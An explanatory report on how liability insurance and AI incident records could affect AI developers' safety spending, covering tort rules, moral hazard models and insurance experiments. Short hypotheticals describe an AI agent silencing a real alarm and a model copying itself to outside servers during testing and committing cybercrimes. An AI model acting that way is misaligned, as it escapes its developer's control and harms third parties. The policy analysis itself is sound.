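# Liability insurance and incident databases as influences on AI developers' safety spending

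## How insurance and incident records could reach a developer's safety budget

Under liability insurance, an insurer charges a regular fee and pays any compensation its customer comes to owe people it has harmed. An incident database is an organised record of events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Insurance exists mainly to spread losses over many payers, and incident databases exist mainly so that people can find out what has already gone wrong. Both can also change what an AI company does beforehand, because the company has a reason to pay for prevention if harm would cost it money or if customers and judges could look it up later. How strong that reason is remains an open question, and the answer may well differ between a start-up with ten customers and a company worth a trillion dollars.

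A developer here is a company that builds AI models, and frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ones. A deployer is a business that uses a developer's model in its own product or operations. Safety spending covers the money, staff time and computing power that a developer gives up to reduce harm. It also includes delay, such as holding a model back for another month of tests, even if the tests themselves are cheap.

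### One claim, from harm to payment

Most of the pressure on developers to spend on safety starts in tort law. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes torts as civil wrongs, rather than crimes, that cause harm and for which the victim can sue.

In a hypothetical case, a developer licenses a model to the operator of a cold-storage warehouse, where it runs the refrigeration as an agent, issuing commands on its own. One night the model mistakes a real pressure alarm for a sensor fault and switches the alarm off. Ammonia leaks into the bakery next door, injures two workers and spoils the stock. The bakery and its workers, who are legally third parties because they have no contract with the developer, together sue the developer for $8 million.

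What they have to prove depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the developer owes them money only if it failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that the careless part of the conduct must also have caused the injury. If the complaint is that the developer never tested how the agent treats alarms, the bakery must show that a test would probably have prevented the leak. An article on developers' liability in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, adds that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. The bakery's case is therefore stronger if other developers run such tests.

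Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the standard examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. Courts apply this rule in only a few settings, including activities they class as abnormally dangerous.

Suppose the bakery wins the full $8 million. The developer pays an annual premium of $600,000 for its liability policy. The policy has a $500,000 deductible, which is the part of a loss the policyholder bears, and a $5 million policy limit, which is the most the insurer will pay above the deductible. The developer therefore pays the first $500,000, the insurer pays the next $5 million, and the developer pays the remaining $2.5 million. Many limits apply to each underlying error, however many lawsuits it leads to. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025)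 gives the example of a data breach that leads to 50 separate suits, for which an insurer with a per-claim limit of $5 million owes $5 million in total. The insurer might also owe nothing, if an exclusion in the policy removes that kind of loss from cover.

Suppose that a safeguard costing $200,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of an $8 million claim from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Without insurance, the safeguard saves the developer $480,000 a year on average (6 per cent of $8 million), which is more than it costs. If insurance covers $5 million of the claim, the developer saves only $180,000 (6 per cent of the remaining $3 million), which is less than the safeguard costs. Economists use the term moral hazard for this fall in precaution when someone else bears the loss. The insurer can restore the incentive if it notices the safeguard and lowers the premium by the $300,000 that it saves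 itself (6 per cent of $5 million), which brings the developer's saving back to $480,000. Much of the debate over insurance and safety is about whether insurers do notice safeguards.

An insurer that can't tell careful developers from careless ones also faces adverse selection. If it charges them all the same average price, the riskier firms seek the most cover and the careful ones find it poor value.

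An insurer's ownership also affects a developer's incentives. A captive insurer belongs to the firm it insures, so premiums stay within the business and put less outside pressure on it. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, who gain directly when losses fall. Most insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, against losses too large for one company to carry. A reinsurer that refuses to cover a kind of risk can in effect close the market for it.

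### Four routes from a harm to a safety budget

After the bakery's claim, the developer's insurance may cost more, and its insurer may renew only on conditions or refuse to renew. Customers and regulators may have read about the leak, and the next plaintiff may be able to use it to prove that the developer knew of the danger.

Insurers can encourage safety through price by basing each customer's premium on its own record or equipment. Trout gives the examples of car insurance, where past claims raise the premium (experience rating), and nuclear power plant insurance, where an engineering rating affects it. Premiums have less influence when claims arrive late. Trout notes that people breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the mass lawsuits came decades later, when a higher premium could no longer correct the behaviour that had caused them. Premiums also have less influence on larger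 developers. A premium of a few hundred thousand dollars can change a small vendor's decisions, but it seems unlikely to delay a frontier model by even a week.

An insurer can demand inspections or particular safeguards, and can decline to insure a firm that lacks them. These conditions may influence a developer even when the premium is trivial, because a developer without insurance can lose sales. Trout reports that general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for doing business with large corporate clients. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist write that smaller AI vendors need insurance to win corporate contracts and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. All three have a stake in this, because they work for or advise the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards and audits for AI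 insurance. Their own example also suggests that a company rich enough to cover its customers' losses itself has less need of an insurer's approval. Microsoft promised in late 2023 to cover customers' copyright losses from its AI tools, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others offered similar promises.

*Publicity.* When harm becomes public, a developer can lose customers, recruits and the goodwill of legislators, even without a court ruling. Ramakrishnan cites a claim that, according to several empirical studies, the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose in it. One of the works behind that claim concerns criminal fraud, where the victims are often the firm's own customers or investors and can take their business elsewhere, which the bakery cannot do. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of recorded AI incidents, provides some direct evidence,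 which is discouraging. It found that many cases involving major technology companies drew few or no formal responses, while deepfakes with no known maker prompted the greatest demand for action. The study warns that its database may not represent all incidents.

Lawsuits also create publicity, because a plaintiff who must prove negligence seeks internal documents. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in its suit against OpenAI that the company rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. The allegation is in the public record whatever the court decides, and Ramakrishnan found similar ones in many other complaints against the company.

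Negligence law deals with foreseeable risks, and an earlier incident is good evidence that a risk was foreseeable. Suppose a bakery sues a developer over a leak, and the developer had already received two bug reports about silenced alarms. If the court admits the reports as evidence, they help the bakery show that the developer knew of the problem and was careless. They may also support punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation when a defendant consciously disregarded a known danger. An incident at a rival company could also help the bakery show that the harm was foreseeable.

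A developer can respond to that prospect by fixing what the reports reveal or by avoiding collecting them. Ramakrishnan considers the second response a serious danger for AI because outsiders depend on developers to discover what their models might do. According to a note on the website of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, companies already gather user complaints and bug reports without labelling them as harms or incidents, and product liability for software may make them even warier of keeping incident records. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Thierer, a critic of broad reporting schemes, said that reports could lead to litigation. Jeanmarie, of the policy group the Future Society, said that a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements would have documented proof of its diligence.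 Both are probably right, because records of warnings help a developer that acted on them and hurt one that did not. A developer that doubts it will act on warnings therefore has reason to avoid recording them.

### Four kinds of record

Which of these routes a record can serve depends on who fills it in and who may open it.

| Record | Who reports | Who reads | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
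| Press-compiled | Journalists and researchers, through volunteers who submit their published accounts | Anyone | Customers can change supplier; lawyers can look for earlier cases |
| Mandatory | Companies that a law obliges to report | A regulator, and the public if the law provides for it | Investigate, penalise, write new rules |
| Confidential | Staff or users, in exchange for protection | A neutral body, which passes on the lessons without the names | Repair the same fault elsewhere, but not punish whoever reported it |
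| Insurance claims | Policyholders who want payment | The insurer and sometimes its reinsurers | Raise the premium, add conditions, refuse cover |

The AI Incident Database is compiled from press reports, and by its own account it holds only incidents notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. Its founders contrasted it with American aviation, where the law requires incidents to be reported to the regulator. No law required such reports for AI at the time, but Ramakrishnan notes that California and New York have since enacted laws that require frontier developers to report certain incidents.

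Each source of reports leaves something out. A company with a legal duty to report has a strong incentive to interpret the definition of a reportable incident narrowly. A confidential scheme may collect reports of near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) that never reach a newspaper, but customers can't use those reports to compare developers. Insurers' claims files attach a sum of money to each loss, which other records mostly don't, though they include only losses that somebody claimed and a policy might cover, and insurers have commercial reasons to keep them private. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends running mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting side by side, because voluntary reports can catch incidents that fall outside the legal duty.

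Insurers need such records because, according to Trout, they normally set prices through a fairly simple statistical analysis of past accidents, which assumes that old patterns will persist. To price the warehouse agent this way, an insurer would want to know how often agents silence real alarms, how many agents are in use, and what the resulting accidents cost. Without that history, it can build a causal model, as insurers do with the physics of hurricanes, but it still needs records of real failures to check the model against. Tests before release are not enough on their own. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that audits may not prevent every incident and that a model's capabilities can emerge unexpectedly after deployment. Without some estimate of the risk, an insurer has no sound basis for offering the developer that $300,000 discount.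 Trout and colleagues concede that, in their own market, insurers that cannot model a technology's risks accurately cannot reward good behaviour effectively.

### Where there is no liability

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes. If the developer legally owes the bakery nothing, there is nothing to insure, and an insurer can't influence the developer's safety spending through the policy's price or conditions.

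In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments sent to that group, Weil and Arnold (2025) disputed a passage suggesting that incentives to insure might by themselves make AI companies bear the costs they impose on society. They argued that companies that don't expect to pay for harm have no reason to buy cover for it and too little reason to reduce it. Requiring them to buy insurance doesn't help much, because the insurer of a firm that courts never hold liable expects no claims and can charge a careless developer the same negligible premium as a careful one. According to Weil and Arnold, companies could escape liability because of gaps in existing law, a safe harbour (a statute that shields firms which meet set requirements), federal law that overrides state law, or courts that rarely enforce the rules.

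Insurers can influence an activity only as far as the law imposes liability for it. This part of the case for insurance seems solid, and Trout, who is far more optimistic about insurers than about liability alone, accepts it too. Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under American law. No state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product, which would bring in the partly strict rules of products liability. Negligence covers the bakery's injuries and spoiled stock well enough. But if the agent had been a sales assistant that defrauded a customer, Ramakrishnan thinks existing doctrine would probably leave the victim without a claim, since negligence protects people against purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. The gap is narrower in the European Union, where a directive treats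 software, including AI, as a product and extends strict liability along the chain of suppliers, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). Member states must write the directive into national law by December 2026.

Stricter liability would not simply mean more safety. Trout favours clear and strict rules because they leave insurers less to gain from legal manoeuvres and more from preventing accidents. Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to do worse for the largest disasters. A developer that would go bankrupt either way gains nothing, under a strict rule, from making a catastrophe smaller, whereas under negligence the extra care might save it in court. (Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause.)

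The choice of liability rule also depends on insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if the cost of their own insurance against injury rises by more than the added safety is worth. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, likewise treat the availability of insurance as one factor in deciding how much liability is reasonable, and they expect different AI harms to need different rules.

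### What would count as evidence

Whether insurance raised a developer's safety spending depends on what the developer would have spent without it. Trout makes a similar comparison for harm, saying that insurance has a net regulatory effect if, even after subtracting moral hazard, harm falls below what markets, liability and self-interest would have produced without it. The effect of an incident database can be judged the same way. In both cases, harm is a better measure than safety spending where it can be counted, because a company can spend heavily on paperwork that doesn't make anyone safer.

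A fall in claims does not necessarily mean fewer accidents, because a firm can also reduce its liability by destroying records of its negligence, as Trout observes. Finding that insured firms are safer than uninsured ones would not show that insurance made them safer, either. People who buy more insurance against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, apparently because worried and risk-averse people do both. Cautious developers may likewise buy more cover and run more tests, without either causing the other.

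No published study appears to have measured how insurance affects a frontier developer's safety budget. The best available evidence therefore comes from other industries, above all from cases where whether a firm had insurance did not depend on how cautious it was, such as when a law required some companies to buy insurance but not similar ones.

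## What economic theory predicts about insured firms' precautions

The developer in the cold-storage example either adopted a safeguard or didn't, but most safety budgets can be a little larger or smaller, and economists usually model them that way. In the standard model, a firm spends x on safety each year. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra million reduces it by less than the last. If an accident would cost the firm L, the firm chooses the x that minimizes x + p(x)·L. It keeps spending until one more dollar on safety reduces its expected loss by only a dollar.

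When a firm bears the whole harm from an accident, Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls the level of care it chooses efficient, because it minimises the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Many firms bear less than the whole harm, either because an insurer pays part of it or because they would go bankrupt first. The model predicts how much less these firms will spend on care.

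### A $10 billion accident

In a hypothetical example, a developer's model might cause a single $10 billion accident. The yearly probability of the accident is 0.02·exp(−0.02x), where x is the developer's safety spending in millions of dollars. With no safety spending, the chance is 2 per cent a year, and each additional $35 million or so halves it.

Let B be the part of the loss, in millions of dollars, that depends on the developer's own choices and comes out of its own pocket. The developer minimises

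x + 0.02·exp(−0.02x)·B

The derivative with respect to x is 1 − 0.0004·B·exp(−0.02x), and setting it to zero gives

x = 50·ln(0.0004·B)

A developer that bears the whole loss has B = 10,000, so it spends 50·ln 4, or about $69 million. If it has only $5 billion in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so B = 5,000 and it spends 50·ln 2, or about $35 million. When B is below 2,500, the formula gives a negative number, so the developer spends nothing.

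If the developer insures the whole loss, its safety spending depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If the insurer charges the same premium whatever the developer spends on safety, the premium is a fixed cost, B is zero, and the developer spends nothing. If the insurer can observe safety spending, x, and charges exactly the claims it expects, the premium is 0.02·exp(−0.02x)·10,000. The developer then faces the same total cost as it did without insurance, so it again spends $69 million. If a flat-premium policy covers only the first $300 million, B is 9,700 and the developer spends 50·ln 3.88, or about $68 million.

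| Arrangement | B, in $ million | Yearly safety spending | Yearly chance of the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, ample assets | 10,000 | $69 million | 0.5% |
| No insurance, assets of $5 billion | 5,000 | $35 million | 1% |
| Full cover, premium blind to safety | 0 | Nothing | 2% |
| Full cover, premium tracks safety | 10,000, through the premium | $69 million | 0.5% |
| First $300 million covered, flat premium | 9,700 | $68 million | 0.52% |

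The bottom row is probably the most relevant to a large developer. A $300 million policy is too small here to cause much moral hazard or to give the insurer much influence through price. Even if the insurer measured the developer's precautions perfectly and adjusted the premium to match, this would restore only about $1.5 million of safety spending. The policy's conditions could still matter more than its price if the developer's customers require proof of insurance.

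### What the insurer can see

Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, analysed both insurers that can observe care and insurers that cannot. His 1986 paper applies the distinction to liability. If insurers can observe care, a risk-averse firm (one that would pay extra to avoid a gamble) with enough assets buys full cover and takes efficient care. If insurers cannot observe care, the firm buys only partial cover and generally takes too little care.

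The developer settles for partial cover because full cover is too expensive. The insurer cannot observe safety spending, but it knows that a fully covered developer will spend nothing, so it charges 2 per cent of $10 billion, or $200 million a year. Without insurance, the developer's average yearly cost would have been $119 million, with $69 million in safety spending and $50 million in expected loss. Few firms would pay an extra $81 million a year to remove the risk. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) conclude more generally that competitive markets typically sell incomplete insurance when insurers cannot observe precautions.

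Shavell expects insurers to be good at getting firms to install physical safety devices, which are easy to verify, but bad at getting them to act carefully. In his example, an electric utility owns a nuclear plant, and insurance weakens its reason to train the plant's operators if the insurer cannot tell how well they are trained. The same distinction applies to an AI developer's safety work. An insurer can check fairly easily whether the developer ran a particular test, but would struggle to judge how hard the staff looked for failures or whether managers would have delayed the release over a bad result.

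Under partial cover, a policyholder's effort to prevent accidents need not change continuously, or even in one direction, as the terms of the policy change. Arnott and Stiglitz showed this in *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988) for the simplest case, in which an accident of fixed size either happens or doesn't. They also found that an insurer can lose money on a policy whose terms fall between those of two policies on which it breaks even.

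In the $10 billion example, suppose the premium does not depend on the developer's safety spending. An insurer can break even by covering $5 billion of the loss for $50 million a year, because the developer still bears $5 billion and spends enough to hold the accident probability at 1 per cent. It can also break even by covering the whole $10 billion for $200 million a year. But it would lose money on a policy halfway between the two, which would cover $7.5 billion for $125 million a year. The developer would bear only $2.5 billion and spend nothing on safety, so the accident probability would return to 2 per cent and the insurer would expect to pay $150 million a year in claims. Evidence about small policies is therefore a poor guide to the effects of large ones.

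### Firms that cannot pay

Shavell gives the example of a judgment-proof party who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident exactly like one that costs $30,000. He also has little reason to buy insurance, because 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses he would not otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, risk-averse parties buy insurance only if their assets exceed a critical level. Risk-neutral parties, which care only about the average result, never buy it if an accident could cost more than they own.

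The liability rule changes how serious this problem is. The calculations so far assume strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes the care the court requires owes nothing, so it has a stronger incentive to take that care. Suppose the court would treat $69 million of safety spending as reasonable care. The developer with $5 billion in assets escapes liability if it spends that much. If it spends only $35 million, as it would under strict liability, it also faces a 1 per cent chance of losing $5 billion, for a total expected cost of $85 million. It therefore spends the full $69 million. In this example, any developer with more than about $3.7 billion in assets would do the same. Ramakrishnan's doubts about strict liability for the largest disasters rest on similar reasoning. The result depends on the court knowing what care is adequate and whether the developer took it, which is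 difficult when the technology is new.

Shavell's assumption that care is effort, which doesn't use up the firm's assets, has drawn criticism. When care costs money, a firm near bankruptcy pays for part of it with money its victims would otherwise have collected, so care is in effect cheaper for the firm. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that negligence produces more care than strict liability if care is only effort, but that strict liability produces more if care costs money. For rare catastrophes the correction is small, as Trout also notes. In the example, it raises the $5 billion developer's spending under strict liability by about $150,000, and negligence still does better.

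A government could require the developer to insure the whole $10 billion. Safety spending would then rise from $35 million to $69 million if the insurer can observe care, but fall to zero if it can't, because the developer would no longer have even its own assets at risk. For this reason, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that compulsory insurance may be worse than requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets when insurers cannot observe precautions. But asset requirements can shut out small firms that ought to be operating.

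Compulsory cover has one advantage even when the premium does not depend on the developer's precautions, because it affects the decision to release a model at all. Suppose a release is worth $100 million a year to the uninsured developer with $5 billion. Safety spending and expected loss cost the developer $85 million, so it releases the model. Including the harm that bankruptcy would leave uncompensated, the total cost is $135 million. It would be $119 million even with the best possible care, so the release should not happen. A compulsory $200 million premium would prevent it. Whether insurance improves safety overall can therefore depend on whether the main danger is careless releases or too many releases.

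### Where insurers might improve on an uninsured firm

In the top row of the table, an uninsured developer already spends the efficient amount, so an insurer can at best leave that spending unchanged. Insurance can have a net regulatory effect only if something else has moved spending away from the efficient amount. Trout's framework starts from this point: he first looks for distortions that insurers might correct, then considers whether they are in a position to do so. Trout's employer, AIUC, would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, though his article states that the company did not fund the research.

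Bankruptcy is the textbook example of what distorts a firm's incentive to take care, but Trout found little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof in the usual sense, so his case for insurance rests mostly on other arguments. He also cites Evans and Gilpatric's point that owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its current assets. A developer with $5 billion in assets and future profits worth another $5 billion to its owners would behave roughly as though it had $10 billion to lose. If the firm is more worried about running out of money through poor sales than through liability, the same model predicts less care than the judgment-proof model does, because safety spending makes that kind of failure more likely.

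Overconfidence is one of the distortions Trout describes. In the example, managers who believe the accident is half as likely as it is spend $35 million, the same amount they would spend if half of the liability disappeared. Trout cites research suggesting that people tend either to round very small probabilities down to zero or to exaggerate them greatly, and he argues that firms have similar biases. An insurer that knew the true odds could base its premiums on them and bring spending back to $69 million.

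Trout argues that the insurer would know the risks better than the developer, partly because insurers price risks for a living and partly because regulators force them to think about disasters. European rules, for instance, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year's reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5 per cent confidence. This is a weaker safeguard here than it sounds, because a once-in-200-years loss is at the very edge of that standard, and $69 million of safety spending makes the $10 billion accident that rare. The argument also depends on somebody knowing the odds, and for a new kind of AI accident the insurer may be guessing too.

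A race for market share is harder to correct. If being first with a new model brings a lasting advantage, a developer may spend its money on capabilities even though safety research would also pay for itself. Trout concedes that premiums alone would not help, because an accurately priced premium leaves the developer with the same trade-off. An insurer would have to fund safety work itself or require a minimum standard. It might be willing to, since it does not gain when one customer beats another to market. Trout expects this to set a minimum level of safety spending, which could still be below the efficient level.

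A stronger argument concerns safety research that rivals can copy. If rivals can adopt a better way of testing models for free, the developer that paid for it captures only part of the benefit, so developers spend too little on this research. An insurer that covers all of them collects the savings from each, which gives it more reason to fund the work. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that tests how well vehicles protect people in a crash, although Trout describes such cooperation as the exception among insurers.

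Reputation works in a similar way. Trout worries about an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania that damaged the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry. A developer weighing its own losses will mostly ignore the harm its accident would do to competitors. An insurer of the whole industry would care somewhat more, but only about damage that led to claims or lost business for the insurer. That could be a small share, because liability policies don't cover most damage to an industry's reputation.

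Because of these distortions, insurers can do more to improve precautions against some kinds of accident than others. A firm whose product injures its buyers loses sales, so it has a reason to make the product safer even without liability. Trout therefore expects insurers to add little to precautions against such injuries, and more to those against rare catastrophes that harm third parties. His example is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims need not be the developer's customers.

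Trout argues that whether insurers use that room depends on the type of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market. He thinks a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covering a few major developers would do best. Although he advocates insurance, he concedes that the market is unlikely to produce such an insurer without government intervention. The theory therefore supports a particular arrangement of insurance, and gives much less support to developers just buying more of it.

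### Fewer accidents or fewer successful claims

An insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by making it less likely that an accident leads to a payment. Trout reports that critics, including the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, point to insurers that encouraged customers to avoid liability through box-ticking exercises or by hiding information.

The incentive to do this can be large. In the example, halving the chance of the accident takes another $35 million a year in safety spending. Suppose the insurer could instead halve the chance that victims win in court by spending $3 million a year on lawyers and paperwork. At the current level of safety, either option reduces expected claims by the same amount. But because the developer now expects half as much liability from an accident, it cuts safety spending from $69 million to $35 million a year, even if its premium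 tracks its precautions perfectly. The accident becomes twice as likely. Expected claims return to $50 million a year, while the expected harm to the public doubles to $100 million.

Work on medical malpractice suggests that legal defence is part of what insurance buyers want. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, observed that doctors typically carry almost complete cover, whereas Shavell's model predicts that firms facing a negligence rule will not buy liability insurance, because they can avoid liability by being careful. Danzon argued that courts' mistakes in deciding what counts as negligence create a demand for insurance against liability and legal costs. She also argued that making doctors pay a share of each claim, the usual remedy for moral hazard, weakens the insurer's incentive to defend them. An insurer's skill in defending claims can therefore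 work against the interests of injured people, although some of the claims that insurers defeat have no merit.

Abraham and Schwarcz also object that competition gives each insurer reason to spend less on prevention than would pay off for insurers as a group. An insurer might spend $10 million working out which tests actually predict dangerous behaviour in a model. Once it writes those tests into its policies, other insurers can copy them, and a developer that has become safer can switch to whichever insurer offers the lowest price. The insurer that did the research may never recover the $10 million.

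They also object that enthusiasts compare the developer's safety spending with what it would be under insurance without inspections, rather than with what it would be without insurance. If full insurance alone would have cut that spending to zero, and the insurer's inspections bring it back to $60 million, the inspections have worked, but the developer still spends $9 million less than it would have without insurance. Insurance can therefore make accidents more common even if insurers do many things to encourage precaution.

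In *Outsourcing Regulation*, the classic statement of the opposing view, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers often have better information and stronger incentives than government regulators. Their condensed version for the Cato Institute starts from the fact that after an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the savings from every covered loss that doesn't happen. They add that competition helps, because an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the customer's premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from rivals that haven't found it.

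Ben-Shahar and Logue compare premiums that vary with precautions to a tax on risk. A regulator must decide whether every firm has to adopt a safeguard, but an insurer only has to estimate how much the safeguard reduces claims and offer that amount as a discount. Firms that can install it cheaply will do so, and the others will pay the higher premium. They also challenge the usual assumption that policyholders know more than insurers. A firm knows which precautions it has taken but may not know how much each one reduces the risk, whereas an insurer can learn this from thousands of other customers.

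Their examples suggest that this works when insurers can verify a precaution and measure its benefit. Car insurers have often taken 20 per cent off the premium of owners who fit Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. The device also protects drivers who don't have one, since thieves can't tell which cars carry it. Insurers can check that a car has the transmitter, and cars are stolen often enough to show how much it helps. Insurers can't verify a developer's precautions against a once-in-200-years accident or measure their benefit. On theory alone, then, Ben-Shahar and Logue seem more convincing about small, frequent AI failures, and Abraham and Schwarcz about catastrophes. The industry-wide insurer that Trout wants would have no rivals to copy it, which weakens the objection about copying, but it would still profit from defeating valid claims.

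### What strict liability changes

Under negligence, a developer's defence depends on whether it took reasonable care, so evidence of care is worth money to its insurer even if the care prevented no harm. A file of completed checklists might be enough evidence. Under strict liability, that file is much less useful, and the most dependable way for the insurer to pay fewer claims is for the developer to have fewer accidents.

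Ben-Shahar and Logue support strict liability for consumer products for a different reason. They argue that it puts the cost of injuries on the insurer best able to act on it. If manufacturers owed nothing for injuries, the victims' health, disability and life insurers would pay. Those insurers rarely know which products their customers use and don't usually charge more to people who buy dangerous ones. A product liability insurer assesses each manufacturer separately, asking about design, quality control and past incidents. The same reasoning would apply to the bakery next to the cold store, because the bakery's insurers know nothing about the refrigeration agent and have no contract with the company that built it.

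The earlier result about firms with limited assets counts against this case for strict liability. The developer with $5 billion spent $69 million under negligence and $35 million under strict liability. Strict liability makes insurers more useful because they gain less from paperwork, but it also increases the need for a good insurer when a developer could not pay for its worst accident. Introducing strict liability alone, or with compulsory cover from insurers that cannot judge precautions, could leave such a developer spending less than under a well-run negligence system.

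Even under strict liability, developers may not be held liable for all the harm they cause. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers who are never brought to court, and call the second case the disappearing defendant problem. It could be common with AI, because a victim of an automated fraud or cyberattack may be unable to find out which company's model was involved. If victims had only a 60 per cent chance of tracing the $10 billion accident to its source, the developer would spend about $44 million on safety instead of $69 million, even under strict liability and with insurance premiums that perfectly reflected its precautions.

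## Experiments and natural experiments on insurance and risk reduction

In theory, insurance makes people less careful, and basing premiums on the precautions they take corrects this. Researchers can test both claims by giving similar people different insurance terms and comparing what they spend on prevention.

*Risk reduction in compulsory disaster insurance* (Mol, Botzen and Blasch, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment on insurance and flood-proofing with 357 people, mostly students, at the University of Amsterdam. Each player had a virtual house and 75,000 units of play money in savings, and a flood could do 50,000 units of damage to the house. In each of 12 rounds, players could pay for flood-proofing, which made later floods less damaging but no less likely. The software randomly assigned players to have either no insurance or compulsory insurance. Insured players faced a deductible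 that varied between scenarios from 5 to 20 per cent of the damage. Most of them paid the same premium however much they spent on flood-proofing, while the others got a discount based on the damage their flood-proofing was expected to prevent.

The table gives the average spending on flood-proofing in the first round, in units of play money.

| Insurance terms | Flood chance of 15% a round | Flood chance of 3% a round |
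|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 7,288 | 2,712 |
| Insured, 20% deductible | 5,421 | 2,727 |
| Insured, 15% deductible | 4,050 | 2,405 |
| Insured, 5% deductible | 3,471 | 1,793 |
| Insured, 5% deductible, premium discount | 8,967 | 3,550 |

When floods were common, insurance with a small deductible cut players' spending by more than half. When floods were rare, insurance with a 15 or 20 per cent deductible made no clear difference. Mol and colleagues conclude that moral hazard is less of a problem when losses are unlikely. That seems right for the larger deductibles, but players with a 5 per cent deductible spent about a third less than uninsured players even when floods were rare, and the difference was statistically clear once all 12 rounds were counted. Uninsured players also spent little when floods were rare, so insurance had less spending to reduce.

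The discount had a large effect at every deductible and at both flood probabilities. It brought spending back at least to the level of the uninsured players, which is roughly what the theory predicts for a premium that tracks precautions. It may have worked partly because it arrived every round, whether or not there was a flood. Players with the discount reported less regret about paying for flood-proofing they turned out not to need. For the same reason, a manager who treats a 1 per cent risk as zero might respond to a certain saving on the premium. A cheap loan that spread the cost of flood-proofing over ten rounds had no detectable effect.

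Players earned about €13 for half an hour's work, and one player, drawn at random, could win up to €700. They knew the exact odds, and the insurer saw everything they did. They were protecting their own property, their choices could not harm third parties, and they could not escape a loss through bankruptcy. The experiment therefore tests the basic mechanism of moral hazard, but it can't show how a judgment-proof firm behaves.

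### Petrol stations in Michigan

The closest real-world test of whether insurance prices make firms safer involves fuel tanks, most of them under petrol stations. Steel tanks can rust and leak, and the fuel can reach drinking water. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for clean-up and for damage to third parties. Owners could buy private insurance with a limit of at least $1 million per leak, or join a state fund with comparable cover.

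*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares three neighbouring states, Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, that set up funds to cover leaks from fuel tanks. Taxes on motor fuel paid most of the cost. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, however old or rusty it was, so the funds gave them almost no financial reason to prevent leaks. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners needed private insurance. Indiana's fund stayed solvent and continued without major changes.

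Private insurers charged much more to cover old tanks than new ones. At one large insurer, yearly premiums ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10 to 20 per cent. In 1997, three insurers quoted between $825 and $1,350 for a new three-tank fibreglass system. For a system of bare steel tanks from 1975, one quoted $3,800, another $5,610, and the third refused to cover it.

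These differences were large enough to affect investment decisions. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more than a single-walled one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, at present value. The timing of replacement changed too. For a station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks, replacing them immediately instead of a year later saved about $3,300 in premiums. Bringing a $100,000 project forward by a year cost the owner about $2,700, under assumptions that Yin and colleagues consider reasonable. An owner in Illinois would have borne the same cost without any saving in premiums.

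The study covered about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003, leaving out 1995 because the policy changed in the middle of that year. It measured how many of every 100 sites, including those that had since closed, had a reported leak each year.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
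| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

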